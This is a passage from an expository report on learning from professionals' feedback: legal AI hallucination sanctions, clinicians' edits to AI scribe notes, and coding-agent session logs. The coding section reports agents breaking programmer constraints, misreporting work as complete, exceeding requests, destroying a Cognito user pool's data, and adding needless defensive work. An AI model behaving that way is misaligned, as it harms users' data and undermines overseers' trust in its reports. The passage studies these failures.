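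Tests with a fixed set of questions are better for estimating error rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools have since surpassed those, so the figures should not be applied to current ones.

Court cases are more useful for showing what kinds of failure happen and how seriously the profession takes them. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer told the court that 90% of his side's citations were accurate. A rater might give a mostly accurate document a good score, but the court fined the lawyer $5,000, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. Many of the fake cases had appeared after he was alerted to the problem.

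Other failures involve no invented cases. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a Cook County, Illinois, case in which a large law firm's brief misrepresented the law fourteen times. The court ordered the firm to pay $49,500 towards the other side's legal fees and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. Catching that required checking the trial record, because a search of legal databases would not have revealed it.

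Professional norms also apply to how lawyers correct errors. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup. An assistant told to delete every fake citation could easily do the same thing, and the result would look fine to a rater. The lawyer would need the assistant to point out that the remaining statements no longer had any support.

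### How checking became a written duty

Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before AI, but the older rules did not specify what this meant for a machine-written draft. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body for American lawyers, addressed this in Formal Opinion 512. It concluded from the profession's existing conduct rules that lawyers must reasonably understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and must verify its output. How much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may do less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

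New York's courts went further with Part 161, a policy that took effect on 1 June 2026. It permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that the review took place, and a judge can impose sanctions if it did not. The rule also applies to people without lawyers, who are the least able to carry out the check.

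The lawyer who signs a filing is answerable for it, even if someone else prepared the text. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One was local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge sanctioned only the other two.

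Lawyers with a written duty to check AI output must still work out how much checking is enough. Williams argues that the rules rely on evidence nobody has collected, such as how often a given tool makes each kind of error on a given task. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. Opinion 512 would let a lawyer check a tool's output less after successful tests, but a tool that summarises short documents well may fail at building an argument from long ones.

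The wording of a rule also affects which errors it catches. New York's model rule specifically mentions fabricated material. According to UNC Law Library, another state now requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". As worded, that requirement also covers some misuse of real cases. Neither phrase covers an adverse decision that the AI left out. Williams points out that a draft doesn't show what is missing from it, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the research.

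## What clinicians change in AI drafts

A clinician can often check an AI scribe's note from memory because she was in the room with the patient, whereas a lawyer has to redo the research to find out what an AI draft left out. She can notice that the note omits the patient's cancer or attributes his wife's leg pain to him. When she corrects the note, the hospital's software may keep both the AI's draft and the version she signed. Researchers have now compared tens of thousands of these pairs.

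### How an edit differs from a rating

Suppose an AI scribe writes "The patient has pneumonia" and the clinician changes it to "The patient likely has pneumonia". A rater comparing two drafts could favour "likely" only if one of them already contained it. The edit shows which words the clinician objected to and what she wanted instead.

Unlike a rater, a clinician editing an AI draft has examined the patient and is responsible for the note she signs. Editing also takes time, so she has some reason to leave alone whatever she does not care about, whereas a rater spends about the same effort whichever draft he picks.

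### Clinicians mostly cut and reorganise

In the invented case of the fuller note, ratings taught an AI scribe to write long notes, and clinicians then deleted half of each one. Real clinicians also cut AI drafts, but they seem to cut less. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. The sections came from 34,726 visits to 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, between December 2023 and April 2025.

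The researchers tested whether clinicians translate a scribe's everyday language into medical language, using a dictionary of 71,386 paired terms such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". They counted a translation only if the everyday term disappeared from a section and its medical equivalent appeared there for the first time.

Clinicians rarely translated everyday terms into clinical ones. The researchers found 7,576 cases, in 5.8% of the sections, and calculated that these accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms clinicians deleted. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in just ten sections. The total number of everyday terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%. If clinicians had mainly been translating, the number of clinical terms would have risen.

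Cho and colleagues conclude that clinicians mostly compress and reorganise the drafts. The falling counts are direct evidence of compression, but dictionary-based counts cannot show that a paragraph has become a list, so researchers had to read the notes to find such changes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, had eight coders examine 713 edits from 200 notes at the same health system. The coders saw clinicians turn long paragraphs into bullet points, move a patient's past surgery into its own field, and delete repeated passages.

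How much clinicians cut depended heavily on the part of the note. The table gives averages per section from Cho and colleagues' data.

| Part of the note | Everyday terms deleted | Share of everyday terms deleted | Clinical terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the present illness | 18.8 | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 34.7% | 9.2 |
| Test results | 5.3 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
| Physical examination | 3.4 | 59.4% | 2.2 |

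Clinicians greatly shortened the history, which retells the patient's story. They kept more of the draft in the assessment and plan, where they set out their own reasoning, and added more clinical terms there than in any other section. A single instruction to write shorter notes would not account for this difference.

Individual clinicians also differed greatly. Among the 207 who had used the scribe for more than ten sections, 175 removed an average of about 17 everyday terms, 28 removed about 133, and four changed none. Differences between groups of specialties were not statistically significant. A scribe trained on everyone's edits might produce drafts of a length that suits few clinicians.

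These results fit what physicians say about AI drafts. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), physicians reported that scribes eased their workload, but their views of the drafts' accuracy and style were largely negative, especially on length and the editing required. In MedArena, by contrast, clinicians comparing AI answers about documentation mostly gave depth and detail as the reason for their choice. The two studies involved different clinicians and different texts, but the MedArena clinicians also did not have to sign the documents they preferred.

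### Do clinicians add doubt?

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied hedging, the use of words such as "likely" and "possible" to make a statement less definite. It covered 62,811 pairs of sections from two commercial AI scribes used in University of California clinics. About half came from primary care and the rest from 32 other specialties.

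Their software matched each sentence in a draft with a similar sentence in the final note. Where a clinician had reworded the sentence, the software searched the words she removed and the words she added for 536 hedging terms. Three reviewers had labelled each term as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither.

The rewording introduced hedging in 4,803 sections where the original words had none and removed all the hedging in 3,135. The researchers also used the reviewers' labels to score the direction of the changes in 6,568 sections. Of these, 52% became less certain overall and 38% became more certain. The average shift was small, at 0.23 on a scale where adding one term of doubt counts as 1, with a standard deviation of 1.33.

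The shift toward doubt was larger for one vendor's scribe (0.34) than for the other's (0.20). By specialty, the shift was largest in dermatology (0.49), while endocrinologists tended to make statements more certain (−0.26). It was nearly the same in primary care and specialist care as a whole. The researchers did not adjust for which specialties used which scribe, so the gap between vendors may partly reflect their users' specialties.

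Clinicians may have added more hedges mainly because they wrote more words. Their replacements averaged 5.45 words per section, compared with 3.8 for the text they replaced. Dividing the published totals by these lengths gives about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 afterwards. The list of terms also includes ordinary words such as "or" and "if", and it has 386 terms for doubt but only 46 for certainty, so a longer passage will tend to score as less certain.

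Direct swaps are better evidence of a change in meaning. Clinicians' most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which they made 71 times, very few for a dataset of this size. Guo and colleagues' coders read 713 edits and found that only 4.1% changed how certain a statement was, while 40.0% concerned tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% concerned medication.

A rare edit can still matter a great deal. In one note the coders read, the draft listed the patient's diagnosis as dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. The clinician changed this to a suspected drug rash, in line with a negative blood test. Without the edit, the wrong diagnosis could have carried over into later notes. The hedging study therefore gives modest evidence that clinicians want more doubt than scribes express, but developers should not conclude from it that scribes simply need to add "possibly" more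 often.

### Why they make these changes

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same research group (Guo, Hu and colleagues) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, half of them in primary care, about their reasons for editing and showed them examples of real edits. Several complained that the scribe turned tentative ideas into firm conclusions. When one said "possibly this" to a patient, the scribe recorded it as definite. Another found that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

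But clinicians sometimes hedge for legal protection as well as out of uncertainty. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", and called this "medico-legal protection in case it turns out differently". An AI scribe that learned from such edits might add protective wording even when the clinician had no real doubt.

Twenty-five of the 30 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements. A neurosurgeon said an insurer may approve an operation only if the note shows that the patient has already tried a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. A rater could easily mistake that detail for clutter. Billing required cancer specialists to list far more about a patient's consent than anyone would naturally say in the conversation. The clinic needs these edits, but a developer might hesitate to train a scribe to write whatever supports a larger bill.

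Other edits depended on who would read the note. A clinician asks a patient about "black stool" but wants the note to read "patient denies melena", using the medical term. One interviewee explained that notes are mainly for clinicians, even though patients can read them. Some clinicians preferred plainer language in the summary that patients receive after a visit. According to AAOS, the American association of orthopaedic surgeons, chart notes "serve many masters", including billing departments, lawyers, colleagues and the patient. In *Listening to the note*, Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson (2026) similarly found that AI scribes created new work for clinicians, who had to adapt the text to local document types and particular readers. The scribes also changed how clinicians expressed their voice and expertise.

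For some corrections, clinicians only needed to know who had been in the room, not local customs. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders from when a nurse came in about a different patient. A transcript may include the nurse's words without showing whom they were about.

### What physicians report as unsafe

Edits show which passages clinicians changed, but not which faults worried them most. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, looked for these worries in comments that physicians at a large American hospital system left about particular visits in the scribe's app. They removed comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. These were the five largest groups:

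| Topic | Comments | Problems physicians described |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Wrong drug names, doses or plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms and missing phone numbers for sleep centres |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns, unsuitable language |
| Discussions during the visit | 59 | Missing risks and benefits of surgery, missing diagnoses or examination findings |
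| Who said or had what | 37 | Statements credited to the wrong person, incorrect past diagnoses |

The remaining comments were about the organisation and content of the history, assessment and plan. In some cases the scribe invented conditions the patient did not have. One complaint about medication was that the scribe gave too little detail on how to taper a drug. Vague tapering instructions could harm a patient who follows them, even if they are accurate.

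The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Physicians reported that the scribes got immunisation records wrong and invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations. Some also said that scribes prevented the mistakes and typing errors physicians make when they take notes while listening. A few liked the patient-friendly language, which many of the Irvine clinicians edited out.

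The comments cannot show how often these problems occur. Only 55 of 470 physicians wrote any, on fewer than 1% of 50,123 visits, and one physician wrote 151 of them. The sleep medicine group of comments seems to come largely from a single specialist. Dai and colleagues warn that physicians who left no comment may still have had concerns, because many may correct an error without reporting it. Edits can record some of these unreported corrections. At Irvine, the largest group of clinicians left the terms unchanged in only 5.5% of their sections.

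### When editing did not improve the draft

The case for learning from edits assumes that edits usually improve a draft. The most serious challenge to this assumption is a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It tested g-AMIE, a research system that questions a patient by text but does not give individual medical advice. The system then drafts a clinical note, with possible diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. A doctor edits both and decides whether to send the message.

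Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases with known answers. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the AI drafts and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. For comparison, they also reviewed drafts by less experienced doctors and by a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They did not know who or what had written each draft. A separate panel of 19 doctors then judged both the original and the edited drafts.

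Across all the groups and parts of the drafts, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to make changes about 40% of the time, rising to 50% for g-AMIE's plans. Yet the panel found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, editing improved the diagnoses in four and made them worse in 13. The human clinicians' diagnoses improved more often, in 12 cases for the doctors and 10 for the other group of clinicians.

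Personal taste could explain part of this result. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes or deleted its reasons for a diagnosis, and these edits may have suited them without helping anyone else. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that language models may be wordy partly because reward models outside medicine score long answers higher. If so, some of the edits removed material that earlier raters had encouraged.

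Other common edits, such as advising more urgent care or removing details the AI had made up, are much harder to explain as matters of taste. The panel may have had no good way to credit these changes. It scored the parts of each note for completeness, accuracy and readability on five-point scales, and judged whether the diagnoses and plans were appropriate. A sentence telling a patient when to go to hospital could save a life but barely change these scores.

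The panel and the reviewers may also have had different readers in mind. In later interviews, seven of the reviewers described tailoring their edits to patients, other clinicians and billing staff. They also wanted to know whether a case belonged in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic, which the software did not show. Vedadi and colleagues point to an earlier case in which agreement among people using a standard form to score notes fell sharply when emergency departments began using scribes.

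Some of the edits behind the 13 worse diagnoses were probably mistakes. Each case had a known answer, so neither taste nor a poor scoring method easily explains the worse results. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in about 82% of cases, according to an automatic check, so reviewers had far more opportunities to spoil a correct diagnosis than to fix a wrong one. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression toward the mean as a possible explanation, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

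The result probably reflects taste, useful changes that the panel could not measure, and error. It shows that an expert's edit does not always improve a draft. But it is a weak test of edits made after a real visit, because the reviewers had never met the patients and knew only what was in the transcript and the draft. They could not phone a patient with a question, and no one would hold them responsible for the text afterwards. Their position was much like that of expert raters, except that they could rewrite the draft.

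The panel members were also judging texts they would not have to use. Defenders of fieldwork could dismiss the verdict for that reason, but the same objection would rule out almost any panel's evidence against edits. Researchers need ways to judge edits that do not depend only on opinions of the finished text.

### How to tell taste from a real improvement

One way to distinguish personal taste from a shared norm is to have ten clinicians watch the same visit and separately edit the same draft. If nine of them add "likely" to the diagnosis, they probably share a norm. If their edits differ but each clinician makes the same kinds of changes in all their notes, the edits more likely reflect personal taste. Both seem to occur in the existing data. The amount of editing at Irvine varied greatly from person to person, while dermatologists and endocrinologists tended to adjust certainty in opposite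 directions.

Agreement would not prove that an edit helps, since a whole profession can share a useless habit. A stronger test would give the note to someone who has to act on it. For example, researchers could randomly assign doctors covering a colleague's clinic to read either the AI's draft or the edited note, then measure how quickly and accurately they find which medication changed at the last visit. If the edited notes led to fewer mistakes but a panel still rated them no higher, the panel's scoring method would be missing a real benefit. If the edits made no difference to speed or accuracy, they might be a matter of taste, at least for that purpose. A similar test could measure whether patients understand their instructions.

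A cheaper experiment would repeat the panel's ratings but tell half the members the setting, the intended reader and the editor's reason for each change. If those members rated the edited notes higher and the others did not, the original disagreement was probably about what the notes were for. Researchers should also score factual corrections separately from cuts, because an average of the two could hide a gain.

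Researchers could test whether meeting the patient matters by having one clinician edit a draft after seeing the patient and another edit the same draft using only the transcript, then checking both sets of changes against the patient's records and later test results. None of these studies made this comparison, which would directly test the main advantage that clinicians' edits are supposed to have over ratings.

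### What edits leave out

Even edits that improve a note don't fully show what the clinician wanted. Someone with twenty notes to sign will probably correct a wrong dose but may leave a clumsy sentence alone. Deleting a sentence is also quicker than writing one, so a hurried clinician may fix more of the scribe's unnecessary additions than its omissions.

Unchanged text is especially hard to interpret. The four clinicians at Irvine who changed no terms may have received excellent drafts, or they may not have read them. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) cites a study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, so some acceptances probably let errors through. A developer who treated every accepted sentence as approved would train the scribe to repeat those errors. The same problem affects the reports of radiologists who accepted an AI's result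 without testing it.

Clinicians may never edit some of the worst drafts. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), some clinicians found the editing insignificant, while others gave it as a reason not to use the scribe. Interviews by Guo and colleagues suggest that some clinicians use the scribe only for the parts of a note they trust it with. The edit records therefore come mainly from the clinicians and tasks that the scribe suits best.

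The records also don't show whether the final version is correct. Guo and colleagues' coders had the drafts and the signed notes but not the recordings, so they could not tell whether a clinician had fixed an error or introduced one. Sometimes a clinician adds a fact from the patient's chart that the scribe never had, and training on that edit could make the scribe more likely to guess.

Comparing an AI draft with the clinician's edited version doesn't show why the clinician made each change. A "likely" added from fear of a lawsuit looks the same as one added because a test result is pending. A developer could ask clinicians to give a reason for each change, but this would take up time that the scribe was meant to save. Many would probably ignore the question, since most physicians in Dai and colleagues' study never typed a comment.

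## What programmers push back on: session logs

A programmer working with a coding agent often tells the agent what to change, which means putting at least part of the objection into words. Session logs preserve these messages, along with what the agent did before and after them. The logs therefore contain the professional's own account of what went wrong, written during the work. Draft-edit pairs lack this account because a clinician who dislikes a sentence in an AI draft can change it without explaining why.

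### How often programmers object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The programmers had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session and links it to the commits that followed (sets of changes saved to a project's history). It also records which lines were written by the agent and which by the programmer.

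In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted about 30% of it, and they or the agents rewrote the rest. These figures cover only the sessions the researchers could match clearly to a commit, a little under half of the total.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back in words in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, together about half of all turns. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, its introductory page. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Interruptions were especially common just after the agent had finished a plan and before it carried the plan out. That step accounts for 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. The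 programmers whom researchers watched at work also kept tight control of the plan.

A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. "Vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway. Expert nitpickers were the most common type even in what Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. This definition of vibe coding depends only on who wrote the code, so it includes programmers who read every line before accepting it, and it might include some of the sessions in the observation study.

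Programmers pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent had written. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits written entirely by the programmer. Programmers can object only to faults they notice, and a security weakness may cause no visible trouble for months.

The figures have changed since April, when the first release of *SWE-chat* contained 6,000 sessions. The April rates of pushback and interruption in the table come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used that release.

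| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-written code that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Turns with pushback in words | 41% | 45.7% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | 4.5% |

The share of code that survived rose by 15 percentage points, but users did not object less often. Agents may have improved while their users became more demanding. The mix of projects and agents also changed, so the two releases are not directly comparable. Users may also have checked less. Baumann and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for why more code survives in vibe coding than in sessions where the user and agent both write code, and it could also apply to the overall rise.

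### How to find a failure in a log

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what programmers objected to. They combined 5,785 sessions from the April release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that programmers had published using SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The 20,574 sessions involve both agents built into code editors and agents run from the command line. Because the two studies share SWE-chat sessions, their evidence is not fully independent.

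The researchers defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the programmer corrects the agent or pushes back. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session whole, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only given an instruction in turn 3. It described each breakdown and quoted the turns that supported the description.

This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. In some, the model had applied its own standards, such as marking down an agent for not asking permission when the programmer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it recorded that an agent had not done something, although this might have happened outside the log. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 records (54%). Without this check, the results would have partly reflected the model's standards for good behaviour instead of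 the programmers'.

Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and found that the process had caught most of the episodes in them. In a sample of 100 episodes, the language model's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for the type of failure, but only 72% of the time for the cause.

Tang and colleagues found about 0.13 breakdown episodes per user turn in code editors and 0.05 on the command line. Both rates are far below the rate of pushback in SWE-chat, even though most of the command-line sessions come from that dataset. In SWE-chat, supplying a missing detail counts as a correction, whereas Tang and colleagues required clear evidence of a breakdown and could count several complaints about one problem as a single episode. Much of the pushback that SWE-chat reports in half of all turns is therefore probably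 ordinary steering.

### Seven kinds of failure

The shares in this table add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the programmer had set | 38.3% | Kept asking for confirmation after being told not to |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the programmer wanted separate pages |
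| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Announced a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Said that files causing an error did not exist |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it was in landscape |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used command syntax that the system did not accept |

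The three largest categories mostly concern how the agent worked with the programmer. Faulty code, which most coding benchmarks measure, comes fourth. It made up 22.9% of episodes in code editors but 8.5% on the command line, where broken constraints rose to 49.5%. Programmers may give command-line agents broader tasks with more rules, but the two groups also used different agents, so the setting may not be the cause of the difference.

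In one of the worst episodes, a programmer wanted to let people log in to an application without a password. The application stored its accounts in a "user pool" on Amazon's Cognito service, and the programmer managed the pool through configuration files. The agent's changes to these files replaced the pool and, according to the programmer, destroyed the existing users' data. Its next attempt would have deleted the pool again. After an angry message from the programmer, the agent wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The programmer undid the changes, repaired the system by hand, and told the agent to plan a safe recovery without carrying anything out.

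Tang and colleagues classify this as a broken constraint, a category they define to cover explicit constraints. But they also write that the agent should have inferred this one once the data loss was visible. Few programmers would think to write "do not delete our customers' accounts" in a request about passwords. The 38.3% therefore seems to include some tacit norms that programmers stated only after an agent had broken them.

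In another episode, the programmer asked the agent to recheck every part of task 211 and confirm that the feature worked, so that any problems would be found before a user ran into them. The agent reported that it had reviewed the documentation and code, run checks, and found all ten items complete. The programmer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because its database had no column for it.

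Such reports are not necessarily attempts to deceive. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. In a separate analysis cited by Baumann and colleagues, the AI research organisation Transluce found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two analyses covered different sessions and probably used different thresholds. For example, an agent that announces a fix after running too few checks has misreported its work, but that might not count as overselling under a stricter definition.

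In 90.5% of episodes, the programmer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including the one with the user pool. Keeping the damage this limited depends heavily on people watching, because in episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without pushback only 3% of the time.

### Why broken constraints make up a growing share

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. A type of failure can become less frequent but make up a larger share if other failures fall faster. For example, 1,000 turns might once have produced 100 episodes, including 30 broken constraints, and now produce 50, including 20 broken constraints. Broken constraints would have fallen by a third, while their share rose from 30% to 40%.

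Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards explain the difference. It is easy to reward code that passes its tests, and rewards may also favour answers that present the task as complete. It is harder to measure whether an agent waited for approval when told to, or described its own work honestly. A test gives the same result whether or not the agent asked before changing a file. Agents also broke constraints and wrote faulty code in the same session less often than chance would predict, which suggests that following rules and writing correct code are partly separate abilities.

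Nobody has tested this explanation against the alternatives. As agents improve, programmers may hand them longer tasks with more instructions, which gives the agents more rules to break. The evidence for the trend is also stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose significantly both in code editors and on the command line, than for inaccurate reports, whose share rose significantly only when the researchers combined the two settings. Command-line sessions contain more inaccurate reports and became more common over the period, so the changing mix may explain some of that rise. It could also explain part of the fall in the overall rate, since command-line sessions have fewer episodes per turn.

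### What a comparison of two answers could reveal

A rater who could run the code and compare two finished answers would catch many faulty implementations, and automatic tests could often catch them more cheaply. A faulty command usually produces an error message. Ratings and tests are reasonably well suited to catching these failures, which occur in about a fifth of episodes.

Whether a rater can spot a broken constraint depends on the constraint. If a prompt asks for a small change and one answer rewrites half the project, a rater can see that. But some of the programmers in these logs had told the agent to mark tasks as done only after they approved, and the finished code would look the same whether or not the agent had waited. If the programmer stated the rule 40 turns earlier, the rater would need to read those turns as well.

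Misread requests are harder to judge, because they can often be read more than one way. The programmer who wanted separate pages had written, "could we paginate?" Many raters would probably have accepted endless scrolling, and some would have preferred it. The misunderstanding became clear only when the programmer asked how to get to the next page. In 44% of the misread requests, the programmer had left out something important.

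Raters might even prefer a response that does more than was asked. To a rater who does not know that the data has already passed a check, a second check would look like good practice. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) looks for one kind of extra work, unnecessary defensive work, such as precautions against a failure that nothing in the project makes likely. It used several language models to screen 18,922 sessions, which produced 6,078 possible cases, and eventually identified 44 recurring situations. The number of cases does not show how common the problem is, because a case was included even if only one model flagged it.

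Someone has to use the software to discover that a report about it is inaccurate. A rater choosing between "all ten items are complete" and "nine are complete and I could not test the tenth" could not have known about the missing database column. Raters may also penalise expressing uncertainty, so they might well have preferred the less accurate report.

A developer could solve part of this by showing raters the whole session up to the answer. Raters would then see an instruction from 40 turns earlier, but not the programmer's next message, which exposed the problem in many of these episodes. Session logs include the programmer's reaction, but they have no second answer for comparison. A developer who reads a complaint about endless scrolling can learn that it was the wrong choice, but not whether the programmer would have preferred numbered pages to a "next" button.

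### How much freedom programmers give their agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers in August and September 2026. All 203 used coding agents, half of them daily. The researchers received 583 submissions but discarded nearly two-thirds, mainly because people had answered implausibly fast.

Respondents scored how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave testing a 4 or 5, but only a third scored planning that high. But differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Much of the rest may reflect how particular people treat particular activities. An agent that always worked independently on tests and always asked about plans would therefore annoy many of its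 users.

Respondents stepped in mainly because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% did so because the agent was about to run a risky command. These reasons resemble the categories that Tang and colleagues found in the logs, so a different method supports their findings. Forty-one percent also said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

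When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted the agent to stop and check with them. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These figures are not directly comparable, since most turns may not be ambiguous, but they suggest agents ask too rarely. Training on ratings may make this worse, since raters in the early Anthropic dataset preferred advice to clarifying questions.

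The survey also shows why developers should be careful about treating approval as praise. The log would record an acceptance even when a programmer approved something without looking closely or fully understanding it. Coding agents often ask permission before running a command or opening a sensitive file. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

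Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade people to give agents more freedom. Two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or ways to undo it. One person wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log". A preference pair would rarely test any of these, because they concern the product around the model as much as the text it produces.

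### Choices made inside the editor

Logs of complaints show what programmers reject. Other researchers have recorded which suggestions programmers choose while writing code and compared the results with those from other ways of judging models.

An early comparison suggested that acceptance is a poor guide to usefulness. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 people, mostly students, work on set programming tasks for 35 minutes, with help from one of seven models or none. Participants accepted 5% of the automatic suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. However, people using the larger model finished tasks about a minute faster than those without help, while people using the smaller one were slightly slower. Neither the gap in acceptance nor the time saved was statistically significant, so this is only a hint. Accepted suggestions from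 the larger model also stayed in people's code longer. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it, so survival is a better sign of usefulness than acceptance, although code can also survive because nobody has read it.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had programmers compare models' suggestions during their own work, so unlike most raters, they had to use the code they chose. Its free extension for a popular code editor showed suggestions from two models, one above the other. The programmer pressed a key to insert one or kept typing to ignore both. In three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices.

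The resulting ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking for coding questions on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and 0.10 or lower with three standard coding tests. This is a point in favour of ratings, since website visitors came much closer than automatic tests to matching the choices of people at work. However, the correlations are imprecise because there were only ten models. The users also took a median of seven seconds to choose, so their choices reflect first impressions of code they might have deleted later.

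*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a test that the same team then built from real programmers' requests. These were much less tidy than the ones researchers write for tests. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style", while others pasted in an error message with no instruction. Models' scores on the new test correlated only weakly with their scores on Aider Polyglot, an editing test built from coding exercises. But the team could make only 109 distinct problems out of 2,672 edits that users had accepted. They left out requests about style, such as adding a comment, and many whose results they could not check automatically, so a test built this way omits many of the preferences that only a person would enforce.

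*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared the satisfaction of 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with benchmark results. The two measures differed substantially and ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in opposite order.

Speed is one reason choices at work may differ from ratings. Many comparison websites hold back the faster answer until both are ready. Cognition, a company that sells coding tools, ran comparisons inside its Windsurf editor without this delay, so users could choose the first answer if it was good enough. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports that the first 40,000 votes put some small, fast models ahead of larger ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2. Cognition's own model also did well, which is a reason for caution. Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) shows that in the final results, as of 30 June, Haiku and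 GPT-5.2 were nearly tied and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 was first.

Programmers who have to wait for an answer have good reason to care about speed, unlike raters who are shown both answers at once. But in-editor votes record only what the programmer wants at that moment, and pushback later in the session may record something different.

### Corrections that leave no trace

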